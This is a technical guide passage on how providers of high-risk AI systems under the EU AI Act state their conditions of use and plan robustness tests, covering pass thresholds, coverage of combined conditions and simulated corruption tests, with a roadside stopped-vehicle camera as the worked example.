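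The camera's purpose also determines its legal class. Point 2 of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. The camera is meant to prevent accidents, so it qualifies as a safety component under the definition the European Union adopted in July 2026. It also meets the definition's alternative test, because its failure endangers people.

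The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, which went to public enquiry in May 2026, follows the same order. In CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), risk identification starts with the intended purpose, then covers foreseeable misuse and the system's risk-related characteristics. The draft defines performance as the ability to achieve the intended purpose and has providers evaluate it in the context of use. A note adds that the conditions of use can significantly affect the result and that a provider can state them explicitly. In standards, "can" expresses a possibility, so this note alone would not oblige providers to state the conditions.

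Next comes the list of attributes. An attribute belongs on it if a realistic change in that attribute could change performance. Article 10(4), in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, offers four useful prompts. It requires data sets to take account of the specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, as far as the intended purpose requires. For the camera, they lead to questions like these:

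- Geographical: how often does fog form on the roads where customers will install it?
- Contextual: does the road have street lighting?
- Behavioural: do drivers with engine trouble stop in the lane, or do they usually reach the hard shoulder?
- Functional: does the system close the lane itself, or only alert an operator?

In their draft on statistical robustness testing, ISO/IEC describe two ways to find attributes. Engineers can work from the top down, breaking the intended domain into parts such as weather, lighting and road conditions, or from the bottom up, starting with failures in field data and looking for the condition behind each one. ISO/IEC recommend starting with the top-down method and justifying the type, variability and intensity of each challenge. They allow the provider to adjust the domain during development as the bottom-up method reveals unexpected conditions. For example,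 engineers reasoning about motorways will list rain and darkness, but old fault reports might also reveal a problem they would probably miss, such as spiders building webs across warm camera housings.

The statement cannot list every condition. The camera's provider settles on light, rain, visibility, camera height and vehicle type. It also considered vehicle colour, but left it out after finding no difference in its existing footage. The provider should record that decision too, because Annex IV of the Act lists the main design choices, with their rationale and assumptions, among the contents of the technical documentation. If black cars later turn out to be a problem at night, an assessor can see what the provider assumed and on what evidence.

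### Limits and combinations

Each attribute needs a limit that somebody can check. In the ISO/IEC draft, attributes can be numerical or non-numerical, so a limit may be a range, a list of categories or a file format. The camera's statement has one row for each attribute.

| Attribute | Limits or values | Observation in service | Foreseeable conditions beyond the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Daylight, dusk, and night with street lighting | Light sensor | Street lighting switched off to save power |
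| Rain | 0 to 10 mm/h, averaged over five minutes | Precipitation sensor beside the camera | Cloudburst, snow |
| Visibility | At least 200 m | Visibility sensor | Dense fog, smoke from a burning vehicle |
| Camera height | 6 to 12 m above the road | Measurement at installation and after repairs | Temporary mounting on a trailer during roadworks |
| Vehicle type | Cars, vans, buses, lorries, motorcycles | Monthly sample of footage that staff label by hand | Fallen loads, people on foot |

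The statement should give a reason for each limit. The visibility limit follows from the task, because the camera monitors 200 metres of road and cannot capture the far end in thicker fog. The rain limit is more of a judgement. The provider might choose it because weather records show that heavier rain is rare at the intended sites, or because water on the lens hides too much of the image at higher rates. Either reason is acceptable.

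The averaging period also affects whether rainfall is within the limit. Suppose rain falls at 30 mm/h for two minutes and then stops. The average is 1 mm/h over an hour, which is well inside the limit, but 12 mm/h over five minutes, which is outside. If the statement gives no averaging period, the provider and the road authority can disagree about whether the camera was inside its domain when it missed a vehicle, and both can be right.

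Some values are acceptable separately but not together, as with the airport bus, which may drive fast or in the rain but not both. The camera's domain includes fog with visibility between 200 metres and 1,000 metres, the threshold below which meteorologists usually speak of fog. It excludes rain and fog together because drops on the lens distort parts of the image while fog lowers contrast everywhere, and the provider has no evidence about the two effects combined. The exclusion also helps because it makes clear weather, rain and fog separate categories that add up to 100%. A provider cannot discuss every combination in the statement, since three kinds of light, three kinds of weather and five vehicle types already make 45. The provider chooses in the test plan which ones to test.

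### Expected frequencies and the baseline miss rate

The ISO/IEC draft lists ranges, categories and the expected distribution as ways for a provider to describe its data. The camera's provider expects 80% of stopped vehicles to occur in clear weather, 15% in rain and 5% in fog. The miss rate is the share of stopped vehicles that the camera fails to detect.

| Weather | Expected share of stopped vehicles | Miss rate | Missed per 10,000 stopped vehicles |
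|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 3% | 240 |
| Rain | 15% | 8% | 120 |
| Fog | 5% | 20% | 100 |
| All | 100% | 4.6% | 460 |

The overall figure is a weighted average: 0.80 × 3% + 0.15 × 8% + 0.05 × 20% = 4.6%. It is true only for this mix. The statement should give all three rates as well as the total, because the total does not show that fog accounts for one stopped vehicle in 20 but more than one miss in five.

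The table must show the share of vehicle stops that occur in each kind of weather. Shares of hours, taken from weather records, can be used instead only if vehicles stop equally often per hour in every kind of weather. Suppose 5% of hours are foggy, but vehicles stop twice as often per hour in fog as in other weather. The weights become 80, 15 and 10, and the overall miss rate rises to about 5.3% with no change in the camera or the climate. A road authority's incident log is a better source than a weather station, provided the log records the weather.

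### Observing the conditions in service

A limit is of little use after installation unless something measures the attribute. The draft cybersecurity standard prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), distinguishes "circumstances", which are short-term conditions that enable or shape a risk, from the "environment", which is the sum of structural and long-term factors. The definitions were written for cybersecurity, but they also help in choosing how to measure an attribute. Rain can start within minutes, so it needs a sensor that reports continuously. Camera height changes only when somebody moves the camera, so a tape measure and a dated installation record are enough.

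The word "circumstances" could cause confusion, though, because Article 13 also uses it, without the short-term restriction. A provider that applied the cybersecurity definition to Article 13 might leave camera height out of its instructions for use, even though a camera at 4 metres could miss every car behind a lorry.

Vehicle type is the difficult attribute to monitor in the camera's table because the software cannot record the type of a vehicle it misses. If it starts to overlook motorcycles, its log will show fewer stopped motorcycles, which could be mistaken for a real decline. The provider therefore specifies a sample of footage that staff label by hand. Before finalising any attribute, a provider should check whether its method of observing that attribute would still work when the system fails.

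### Conditions and uses beyond the limits

The last step covers conditions outside the domain and foreseeable misuse, which are easy to confuse. Snow is a condition outside the camera's domain, but if the road authority keeps relying on automatic lane closure when it snows, that is foreseeable misuse. Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose in a way one could reasonably expect, given how people behave or how the system interacts with other systems, whether or not these use AI. CEN-CENELEC add in the risk management draft that the behaviour of all types of relevant users counts, and that misuse can be intentional or unintentional.

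The camera's provider can foresee that a contractor will mount it on a trailer during roadworks because nothing taller is available. A control room may start using it to look for pedestrians. The authority's traffic-management software may treat "no stopped vehicle" as "lane clear" and raise the speed limit, which would be misuse even though nobody was careless. Each entry should include a response, such as a warning to the operator, a block in the software or a statement that the control room must watch the road by other means.

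Providers must give deployers much of this information. Paragraph 3(b) on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy and robustness that the provider tested and that users can expect. They must also state any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect those levels, and any that may create risks in intended use or foreseeable misuse. The Act requires input specifications only "when appropriate", but this qualifier does not apply to the circumstances. A provider could perhaps argue that a camera needs no input specification, but it could hardly justify leaving fog out of the listed circumstances.

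The technical file is separate from the instructions and has different readers. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, it contains the system's intended purpose, the hardware it is meant to run on, its capabilities and limitations, and test reports that the responsible persons have dated and signed. Authorities and assessors can read the file, but the road authority normally receives only the instructions, so a limit that appears in the file but not in the instructions does not protect anyone on the road. Small and medium-sized companies, and since July 2026 somewhat larger ones, may supply the Annex IV elements on a simplified form, but their instructions must still list all the same circumstances.

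### A statement for CV ranking

The same procedure works for software that ranks CVs, with different attributes. A hypothetical provider might write:

- Occupation: bookkeepers, accountants and payroll clerks
- Country: jobs in Austria
- Language: German
- Document format: PDF or Word files with readable text, no scans
- Date range: evidence from applications received between January 2024 and June 2026, valid until June 2027

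The camera's table has no equivalent of the date range. Evidence about CVs goes out of date faster than evidence about lorries, because employers change what they look for and applicants change how they write. If half of all applicants begin to draft their CVs with the same chatbot, the change will not breach any of the other four limits. With an expiry date, the provider at least has to test again on newer applications.

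Misuse of CV-ranking software is also easier to foresee. A recruiter who is pleased with the results for bookkeepers will try the software on sales managers. Another will read only the top 20 CVs in the ranking, so everyone else is automatically rejected. Because the inputs describe people, the instructions must also state, when appropriate, how well the software performs for the specific groups on whom the employer will use it.

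### What goes wrong

The most common temptation is to write limits that nobody can measure, such as "good visibility" or "normal traffic", because they are quick to write and sound reasonable. An assessor can easily detect them by asking two engineers to sort the same 100 clips into inside and outside the domain. If the engineers disagree on 30, the limit is too vague. Another sign is a log that never records the system outside its domain in a whole winter. This probably means that nothing was measuring the conditions, though the weather may have been mild. Even a precise limit on rainfall can be impossible to measure if the nearest rain gauge is at an airport 30 kilometres away.

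A statement whose limits are copied from the training set describes what the provider happened to collect. Its limits tend to be odd numbers. For example, it might allow rain "up to 7.3 mm/h" because that was the wettest clip in the collection. It will also omit attributes that never varied in the data, such as camera height if every training camera hung at 8 metres. Article 10 instead starts from the setting of use and requires providers to identify gaps in the data and ways to address them. The range of the training data is still relevant evidence, and a provider may sensibly restrict its system until it has more data, but the provider should then say so and name the missing data. A maximum is weak evidence, since a single clip at 7.3 mm/h is little evidence of performance in heavy rain.

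A domain can also be accurately stated and measurable but too narrow to be useful. Suppose the camera's provider allowed only clear weather in daylight. If half of all hours are dark and 80% of the others are clear, the camera would be inside its domain for 40% of the year and outside it for about 5,260 hours. Control room staff would have to watch the road for all of that time. When a domain is this narrow, deployers usually stop observing its limits, so the domain itself creates misuse that the provider could have foreseen.

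The worst case is a provider that tests first and then chooses the domain to fit the results. If it excludes fog from the earlier example of 10,000 stopped vehicles, the camera misses 360 out of 9,500, and its miss rate falls from 4.6% to 3.8% although the camera has not changed. Safety on the road may get worse, because the 500 vehicles that stop in fog still have to be detected. If the camera switches off in fog and nobody takes over, the total number of missed vehicles rises from 460 to 860, or 8.6%. The exclusion helps only if whatever replaces the camera in fog misses fewer than one vehicle in five.

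Even without bad intent, dropping the conditions with the worst test results makes the reported miss rate too low, because some of those results are bad only by chance. Suppose a provider tests a camera in 20 conditions, with 100 stopped vehicles in each, and the true miss rate is 5% in all of them. By chance, some conditions will show 2% and others 9%. If the provider drops the worst five, the other 15 will average about 4%, but new data from those same 15 conditions would average about 5% again.

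A provider can legitimately narrow a domain, as a car developer does by excluding heavy rain. But the ISO/IEC draft requires the provider to set pass thresholds before the assessment and to justify any division of the test data into regions, so that the division doesn't skew the result. In an honest revision, the provider assigns a new version number and gives a reason other than the score. The provider also keeps the old results in the file, tests the narrower domain on new data, and explains who will watch the road in excluded conditions such as fog.

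Dates should reveal whether a provider has dishonestly rewritten the statement to fit its test results, but Annex IV of the Act requires dates only on the test reports, not on the description of the conditions of use. It also calls for a record of relevant changes to the system, but a provider could argue that rewriting a table doesn't change the system. An assessor should therefore ask for every earlier version of the statement, compare the dates with those on the test reports, and look closely at any limit set just short of the first bad result. Narrowing a domain after release raises further problems because customers have already bought the system for use in the wider domain.

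### Does the law prevent a self-serving domain?

The AI Act appears to let the provider decide the conditions of use. The provider specifies the intended purpose, the data need to reflect the setting of use only to the extent that this purpose requires, and no provision sets a minimum breadth. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) criticises the definition of foreseeable misuse because it relies on an intended purpose without explaining whose intention counts or whether it must be stated in advance. Article 3(12) resolves the first point by referring to the use that the provider intends, but this adds to the concern that providers will define domains to suit themselves. The second criticism is stronger. Article 3(12) ties the purpose to documents that the provider supplies, so an unwritten intention should not count, but it does not require those documents to predate the tests.

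Foreseeable misuse limits this freedom, because excluding a condition does not remove its risk from the provider's file. A provider can exclude fog from the camera's domain, but it knows that fog will come and that some control rooms will leave the camera running. According to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* pages, risk management should cover a system's known and reasonably foreseeable risks. CEN-CENELEC's risk management draft links conformity to an overall residual risk that is acceptable both for the intended purpose and under foreseeable misuse. According to another recital on the same site, deployers should also learn about "intended and precluded uses".

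The statement of conditions of use can change the kind of evidence the provider must give. Inside the domain, the provider must declare a level of performance. Outside it, the provider must deal with the risk and disclose the circumstance. It might claim to have done both by warning that the camera is unsuitable for fog. Article 13 does not clearly oblige it to publish the 20% miss rate. The better reading is that a provider that has measured the rate should disclose it, because instructions must be complete as well as concise, but no court has yet confirmed this.

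The protection is even weaker when an exclusion takes a product out of the high-risk class. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers to use Copilot, its general-purpose assistant, to screen job applications. If an employee does so anyway, the employer may have changed the intended purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system without noticing. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry calls such provisions a potential "massive time bomb". Under the July 2026 amendment, the original provider must give the new provider documentation, technical access and details of known failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A one-sentence exclusion can therefore relieve a company of both the high-risk duties and the duty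 to help the new provider.

The camera's provider would find it harder to do the same. It might relabel the product as a tool for smoother traffic, but the system would still qualify under Article 6(1b), which the European Union added in the same amendment, if its failure would endanger health and safety. A camera that fails to close a lane behind a stopped lorry would clearly do so.

When a high-risk system has a narrow stated domain, the buyer probably has more influence than the regulator. A road authority can put its own weather records into the tender and reject any camera whose stated domain excludes one in twenty of the stopped vehicles on its roads. A job applicant whose CV falls outside a system's limits cannot do this and depends on the employer to ask whether the stated domain covers such CVs.

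## Planning the tests: data, coverage and pass thresholds

Once a provider has stated the conditions of use, it must decide what to test, which data to use, and which results count as a pass. DIS 24029-3, the draft standard on statistical robustness testing, has the most useful procedure for this. ISO/IEC have not yet published a final version.

The draft covers only neural networks. It would therefore cover the roadside camera, which uses one, but not CV-ranking software built on decision trees, even though the AI Act's robustness requirement applies to both. The provider of such software can still use most of the procedure, because the two main pass rules require only feeding the system inputs and recording its outputs.

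### From the stated domain to the test plan

In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The table separates the two for the stages before release.

| Stage | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Specify robustness objectives and metrics; set and justify thresholds | Work from the domain down to perturbations; describe the type, variability and intensity of each |
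| Design and development | Describe the data; set and justify thresholds for newly found risks | None |
| Verification and validation | Cover the domain as far as possible with representative data; test perturbations separately where possible, and in meaningful combinations | Keep the content of test data independent of training data |
| Deployment | In any retest, consider how the arithmetic of each operation has changed | Retest after a change of numerical precision or software |

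A perturbation is a defined change to an input. The provider finds perturbations in the same two ways it finds attributes, from the top down and from the bottom up. Working from the top down, the engineers turn "rain" in the statement into drops on the lens, spray from lorries and headlights reflected off the wet road. Working from the bottom up, if old fault reports show that masts sway in strong wind and blur the image, they add sway as a new risk with its own threshold.

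The draft lets a provider postpone setting a threshold from inception to development and base it on a first measurement of performance. This is sensible, because nobody knows at the outset what the system can achieve, but it also lets the provider see some results before choosing the threshold. The final test should therefore use new data. The ISO/IEC technical specification *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025) defines test data as separate from both the training data and the data developers use to choose between models. Article 9 of the AI Act also requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand.

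Test clips in separate files are not necessarily independent. Suppose a lorry breaks down in front of the camera, and the provider cuts the footage into 20 clips, ten for training and ten for testing. The model is then tested on the same lorry, road and weather it was trained on. Even if all 20 clips go into the test set, they contain much less information than clips of 20 different breakdowns. An assessor should therefore ask how many separate incidents the test set contains.

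### Three kinds of test data

In the draft, ISO/IEC distinguish three kinds of data for robustness tests. The right kind depends on how the provider will introduce the perturbation and judge the result.

- One representative set: ordinary examples from the domain, such as 4,000 clips of stopped vehicles. Software then perturbs each clip, for instance by adding noise. This kind suits automated tests under either of the main pass rules.
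- Matched pairs: two versions of each example that differ only in the property under test. The provider could film a parked test car before and after fog arrives. Pairs mostly suit tests that check the system's response to each example.
- Two contrasting sets: one set from normal conditions and another from the difficult condition, such as 2,000 clips in clear weather and 500 in fog. The sets may differ in size and come from different sources. They mostly suit comparisons of average performance.

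The normal examples in both pairs and contrasting sets must represent the intended domain. The provider must also document and justify how it selected, generated or altered the data.

Two contrasting sets are the easiest to collect, but their results are also the easiest to misread. The draft requires the property under test to be the main difference between the sets, but fog often comes at night. Suppose the camera misses 3% of stopped vehicles by day and 9% at night, and fog makes no difference. If 20% of the clear clips and 70% of the fog clips are from the night, the camera will miss 4.2% in the clear set and 7.2% in the fog set. The provider would then attribute the difference of 3 percentage points to fog, when darkness caused it. To avoid this, the provider can compare clear and fog clips separately for day and night.

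### Two main pass rules

Under the performance-drop rule, the provider measures average performance in normal conditions and again in the difficult condition, and the system passes if the difference is below a threshold. Under the failed-case rule, each test case has an expected response, and the system passes if the share of cases in which it doesn't respond as expected is below a threshold. Under both rules, the provider must set the threshold before the assessment.

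The same results can pass one rule and fail the other. Suppose the provider adds noise to 1,000 clips. The camera detected the vehicle in 950 of the originals. With noise, it misses 40 of those vehicles but detects 30 that it missed before, for a total of 940. The detection rate has dropped by only 1 percentage point, but the output has changed in 70 clips, or 7%. The camera would pass a rule that allows a drop of 2 percentage points and fail one that allows changes in 5% of clips.

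The failed-case rule suits perturbations that engineers can define exactly and that have an obvious correct response. For example, swapping two letters in a CV should not change the applicant's rank. A test that only checks whether the output stays the same is cheap because it needs no labelled data. However, a camera that fails to detect a motorcycle both with and without noise passes such a test, so the provider still needs to test accuracy on labelled data.

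The performance-drop rule suits conditions where nobody can specify the right response to each change, or where no matched examples exist, such as a new region. ISO/IEC recommend it especially for conditions outside the domain. A provider can reasonably apply it inside the domain too, because the draft elsewhere requires providers to measure the drop from each in-domain perturbation where possible. The rule's wording, however, refers to a difference between in-domain and out-of-domain data, which would exclude rain for this camera.

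A third rule uses an estimate of the probability that random perturbations will make the system violate a robustness property. The system passes if the estimate is below a critical probability, which the provider must also set beforehand. This rule is useful when failures are too rare to appear in a few thousand ordinary tests.

ISO/IEC reserve two other measures for comparing models. One estimates the smallest perturbation that could change a network's decision, and the other measures how sharply the network's output space curves. According to the draft, providers should not use either alone as an absolute assessment, because scoring better than another model does not show that a model is good enough. This is a recommendation ("should"), so a provider that relied on one score alone would break no requirement, but an assessor should still reject the argument.

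### A threshold for the camera

A threshold needs a reason that does not depend on the test result. The camera's provider could start from the number of missed vehicles the road authority can accept. Suppose the authority's existing detectors miss about 500 of every 10,000 stopped vehicles, and the authority wants the camera to do no worse. With the expected mix of weather, 8,000 of the 10,000 vehicles stop in clear weather, 1,500 in rain and 500 in fog.

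At a miss rate of 3%, the camera misses 240 vehicles in clear weather. If the authority accepts a miss rate of 10% in rain, that allows another 150 misses and leaves 110 for fog, or 22% of the vehicles that stop in fog. The largest acceptable drops in detection rate from clear weather are therefore 7 percentage points in rain and 19 in fog. The camera misses 8% of vehicles in rain and 20% in fog, which are drops of 5 and 17 points, so it would pass.

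The split between rain and fog is a judgement. The authority might set a stricter limit for fog, because drivers in fog have less time to see a vehicle that the camera missed. The 500 figure is only slightly more than the 460 vehicles the camera was already expected to miss, so an assessor should ask for the records behind it.

The number of clips matters too, because the draft compares the measured drop with the threshold and requires no margin for chance. If a worse camera truly misses 26% of vehicles in fog, and its 3% miss rate in clear weather is known, it has about a one-in-five chance of scoring below 22% and passing when tested on 50 fog clips. With 1,000 clips, the chance is well under 1%. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, suggest that standards require confidence intervals for safety-relevant metrics. A provider can apply this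 without waiting for a standard by requiring the whole interval to be below the threshold.

### Covering the combinations

The test plan must also specify which combinations of conditions to test. The camera's provider might divide its test conditions into bins, assuming that the camera performs similarly throughout each bin.

| Attribute | Bins | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Ordinary daylight; low sun; dusk; night with street lighting | 4 |
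| Weather | Clear; rain up to 2.5 mm/h; heavier rain up to 10 mm/h; fog | 4 |
| Camera height | 6–8 m; 8–10 m; 10–12 m | 3 |
| Distance to vehicle | Under 70 m; 70–135 m; 135–200 m | 3 |
| Vehicle type | Cars and vans; buses; lorries; motorcycles | 4 |

Rain and fog are in one row because the domain excludes them in combination. The table also adds distance, because a distant vehicle is smaller in the image and probably harder to detect. The statement sets no limit on distance, since every camera watches the same 200 metres of road.

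These bins give 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 576 combinations. If the provider spreads 4,000 clips of stopped vehicles evenly across them, each combination gets about seven. A camera with a 35% miss rate would still detect all seven vehicles about 5% of the time, because 0.65^7 is about 0.05. Seven detections out of seven therefore show, at 95% confidence, only that the miss rate for that combination is below about 35%.

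Seven clips are also too few to distinguish combinations in which the camera performs well from those in which it performs badly. If its true miss rate in a combination is 20% of vehicles, there is a 21% chance that the seven clips will show no miss. If the true rate is only 3%, there is a 19% chance that they will show at least one. To reduce the upper limit to 3%, the provider would need 99 clips of each combination without a miss, or about 57,000 clips in total.

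Real footage would not cover the combinations evenly either. If 5% of the clips show fog, the provider has 200 clips for 144 fog combinations, and many of those combinations will have no clips.

The draft requires tests only on "meaningful combinations" and doesn't define the term. One way to make it precise is pairwise coverage, which requires every bin of each attribute to occur at least once with every bin of every other attribute. A set of 16 well-chosen combinations can include all 129 such pairs. The provider can then use 250 clips for each combination. If the camera misses nothing in those 250 clips, its miss rate in that combination is below about 1.2% at 95% confidence.

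The other 560 combinations remain untested. The provider will have tested motorcycles at night, motorcycles in heavier rain, and heavier rain at night, but perhaps never a motorcycle at night in heavier rain. The camera might miss the motorcycle's single tail light among reflections only when all three conditions occur together. The 16 tested combinations cover only 16 of the 64 possible combinations of light, weather and vehicle type. Pairwise testing works well for ordinary software faults that one or two settings trigger. It is less convincing for a camera, because each added difficulty may obscure a little more of the image.

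Risk-weighted sampling starts from the consequences of failure instead. Under the ISO/IEC testing specification, testers combine the likelihood and consequences of each risk to set priorities. If the provider judges that a miss is twice as serious in rain as in clear weather, and four times as serious in fog, it multiplies the expected 240, 120 and 100 misses per 10,000 stopped vehicles by 1, 2 and 4. It then divides its 4,000 clips in proportion to the resulting weights of 240, 240 and 400.

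| Weather | Clips by frequency | Margin of error | Clips by risk | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 3,200 | ±0.6 points | 1,091 | ±1.0 points |
| Rain | 600 | ±2.2 points | 1,091 | ±1.6 points |
| Fog | 200 | ±5.5 points | 1,818 | ±1.8 points |

The margins are at 95% confidence. The result for fog becomes three times as precise, while the result for clear weather becomes somewhat less precise. The margin for the overall miss rate also grows, from about 0.6 to 0.9 points. The provider must weight the results by the expected shares of 80%, 15% and 5%, because fog makes up almost half of this sample. Weighting brings the overall miss rate back to 4.6%, from a raw rate of about 12%.

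The weights depend on what the provider already expects, so a weakness that nobody suspects gets few clips. Even 1,818 fog clips leave only about 13 for each of the 144 fog combinations. A reasonable plan uses both methods. For example, the provider could use 800 clips for pairwise coverage, with 50 for each of the 16 combinations, and allocate the other 3,200 by risk. It should also list the combinations it did not test. If one later turns out to be common on a customer's road, the provider will know it has no direct evidence about that combination.

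### Retesting after a change of hardware or precision

The provider may run these tests on a large server and then install the model on a small roadside computer. To make the model fit, engineers often convert its numbers from 32 bits to 8 bits, which leaves only 256 possible values for each. A distant motorcycle that scored 0.51 on the server might then score 0.49 on the roadside computer, and a camera that raises an alarm at 0.50 would miss it. Conversion is likely to affect borderline detections most, and these are common in difficult conditions, so the model may lose more detections in fog than on average.

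The order of calculations can change the result even if the precision stays the same. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Different chips and software libraries may order their sums differently, though the resulting differences inside a network are usually much smaller than in this example.

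The draft only recommends a retest after such a change. Its "shall" applies to how a provider carries out the retest, so a provider that skips it breaks no requirement of that clause. This is a weakness, because the converted model is the one that closes lanes. The retest also takes little effort, since the provider can run the same 4,000 clips through both versions and compare the outputs, without new footage or labels. It should then check the converted version against the original thresholds, separately for clear weather, rain and fog.

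### Who should set the threshold?

The ISO/IEC draft gives no threshold values. The organisation that carries out the assessment must set each threshold based on the task, the domain, the use and existing good practice. The European drafts give no values either. CEN-CENELEC's draft on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. In prEN 18281, a March 2026 draft on evaluating computer vision, CEN-CENELEC define dozens of metrics and warn that these do not by themselves guarantee stable performance across operating conditions. For robustness, the draft refers readers to prEN 18229-2, which no longer covers that topic.

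Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that general standards of this kind leave too much to the provider. They say a robustness claim means little until somebody specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and which perturbations the system must withstand. Both depend on the use, the data and the type of model. They wrote before the contents of DIS 24029-3 were known, and doubted that one document could be specific enough. The draft largely confirms their doubt, because it provides a procedure and pass rules but no list of perturbations for any particular use.

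Tamponi and colleagues propose adding standards for particular domains, each listing relevant perturbations, their causes and possible remedies. The European standards organisations would also maintain a shared repository of recommended tests, metrics, thresholds and benchmarks. Providers could add their experience and propose new methods, so guidance could be updated between revisions of a standard. Tamponi and colleagues find support for this in the Commission's original 2023 request, which they read as asking for at least a range of technical options and guidance on applying them.

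Two studies of image classifiers for disease show how much context matters in testing. In one, researchers tested a kidney cancer classifier on changes to tissue images designed to deceive it. In the other, researchers took a tuberculosis classifier trained on chest X-rays from China and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both systems were neural networks for medical images, but the tests had almost nothing in common.

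The example supports a narrower conclusion than the one drawn from it. The researchers chose different questions for the two systems, but this does not show that either system needed only one kind of test. A hospital would want a kidney cancer classifier that also works on another hospital's images. Since both systems are medical, a single standard for healthcare would not have settled which tests to run. Standards specific enough to do so would have to be written for individual tasks, of which there are a great many.

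Bisconti and Galisai defend general standards, as long as they contain no thresholds. A miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis, so no single number can suit both. They would put general methods, such as tests of unfamiliar inputs and of performance under stress, in one standard and set the thresholds in sector profiles. A profile for clinical triage might set a minimum share of ill patients that the system must detect, at given levels of disease prevalence. A rail profile could use the same tests with different thresholds and operating conditions. Laboratories could then reuse their tools and expertise across sectors.

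Both proposals therefore include a general layer and a specific one, but they disagree mainly over how much the specific layer must contain. For Bisconti and Galisai, it mostly adds metrics, conditions and thresholds to shared tests, while for Tamponi and colleagues, it must also help providers choose the perturbations and tests. Both seem partly right in the camera example. The performance-drop rule works equally well for cameras and CVs, but no general standard would specify testing a motorcycle's tail light on a wet road.

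Biometrics provides an example of the layered approach. CEN's *Personal identification* (2026) is a final draft specification for testing products such as fingerprint readers. Its general part defines the tests and names their parameters, and "application profiles" will set the values and passing criteria for each use. The formal vote on the general part closed in March 2026, but the parts for fingerprints and faces, which are to contain the profiles, are still only planned, so the values and criteria are not yet set.

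Most sectors had no established AI standards of their own in early 2025, according to OECD's *Making digital regulation work* (2025). The exceptions it lists include a British framework for healthcare and the ISO specification for road vehicles, neither of which covers a roadside camera. Sector profiles would also add to a small provider's costs. OECD puts the usual price of a standard at 100 to 300 euros and counts about 35 planned for the AI Act, so buying them all would cost about 3,500 to 10,500 euros before any sector profiles.

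Of these proposals, the repository could probably help soonest, because it does not require agreement on a single number. ISO/IEC already tell organisations to consider good practice when they set thresholds, but organisations can only do so if somebody publishes it. If road authorities recorded the miss rates they had accepted in fog, the camera's provider would have something better than its own judgement to justify 22%. However, providers have little reason to publish thresholds their products failed to meet, so a voluntary repository would tend to collect thresholds that are easy to pass. Buyers such as road authorities have less to lose from publishing the thresholds they use.

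## Perturbation and corruption tests

A corruption test measures how much performance a system loses when its inputs get worse in ordinary ways, for example through noise, blur, rain or typing errors. The tester takes inputs with known correct answers, alters them by a defined amount and runs the system again. Corruption tests differ from simulated attacks because the alterations are not designed to deceive the system.

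Testers simulate bad conditions partly because real examples are scarce. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), a well-known test set of real foggy road scenes contains only 101 images. The provider of the roadside camera can use software to add fog or rain of any intensity to every clip it owns.

### Building a test

The provider first chooses corruptions based on its stated domain. The camera's domain includes rain, fog and night, so the provider simulates all three, as well as the mast sway it found in old fault reports. It may also simulate snow, but only to learn what happens outside the domain.

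Next, it ties each level of severity to a physical quantity. Without this step, "severity 3" only means that somebody thought the picture looked fairly bad. Fog is the easiest case because it follows a simple model, in which each pixel of a foggy image is a mixture:

I = J × t + A × (1 − t)

Here J is the pixel's value in clear weather, A is the brightness of the fog, and t is the share of light that gets through. Visibility is roughly the distance at which t falls to 5%. At the camera's limit of 200 metres, t is 5% for a vehicle at the far end of the monitored road and about 22% for one halfway along. A simulated clip can then carry the label "visibility 200 m", which the road authority can compare with readings from its visibility sensor.

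The severity of simulated rain is harder to tie to a physical measurement than that of darkness or smoke. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) simulated disaster conditions for drones that search for missing people. They stated the loss of light in photographic stops and the thickness of smoke as optical depth, but they found no usable image measurement for rain and defined its severity as streaks per megapixel, which rain gauges don't measure. The camera's provider could film real rain beside its precipitation sensor, then adjust the simulation until the simulated and real rain look alike at several rainfall rates.

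A physical scale makes severities comparable only within one type of corruption. In the drone tests, the heaviest smoke and the heaviest dust reduced image contrast almost equally, but one detector found 39% of people in smoke and 6% in dust. Effects measured in pixels need particular care. The strongest motion blur was 100 pixels long in one set of images and 16 in the other, although most people were a similar size in both. At these strengths, detectors found almost nobody in the first set and 33% to 48% of people in the second. A provider should therefore state blur relative to the size of the object.

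The provider then applies the corruptions to clips held out from training, without changing any of the system's settings. Vinaykumar and Kamasani chose each detector's confidence threshold once, on clean images, and kept it fixed. If a tester lowered the threshold for each kind of weather, the result would not describe the system as it will be installed.

Finally, the provider compares each clip with its altered copy. Because the vehicle, road and light are the same in both, small effects are easier to see. Suppose that in 1,000 clips, adding light rain makes the camera miss 15 vehicles it had detected and detect 5 it had missed. The miss rate rises by 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of about 0.9 points at 95% confidence. With two unrelated sets of 1,000 clips, the margin would be about 1.6 points, and the provider could not tell whether light rain had raised the miss rate.

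For the camera, a test with five levels of simulated rain might give these results:

| Simulated rain | In the stated domain? | Miss rate | Drop from clear weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 3% | |
| Level 1: 1 mm/h | Yes | 4% | 1 point |
| Level 2: 2.5 mm/h | Yes | 5% | 2 points |
| Level 3: 5 mm/h | Yes | 7% | 4 points |
| Level 4: 10 mm/h | Yes | 11% | 8 points |
| Level 5: 20 mm/h | No | 18% | 15 points |

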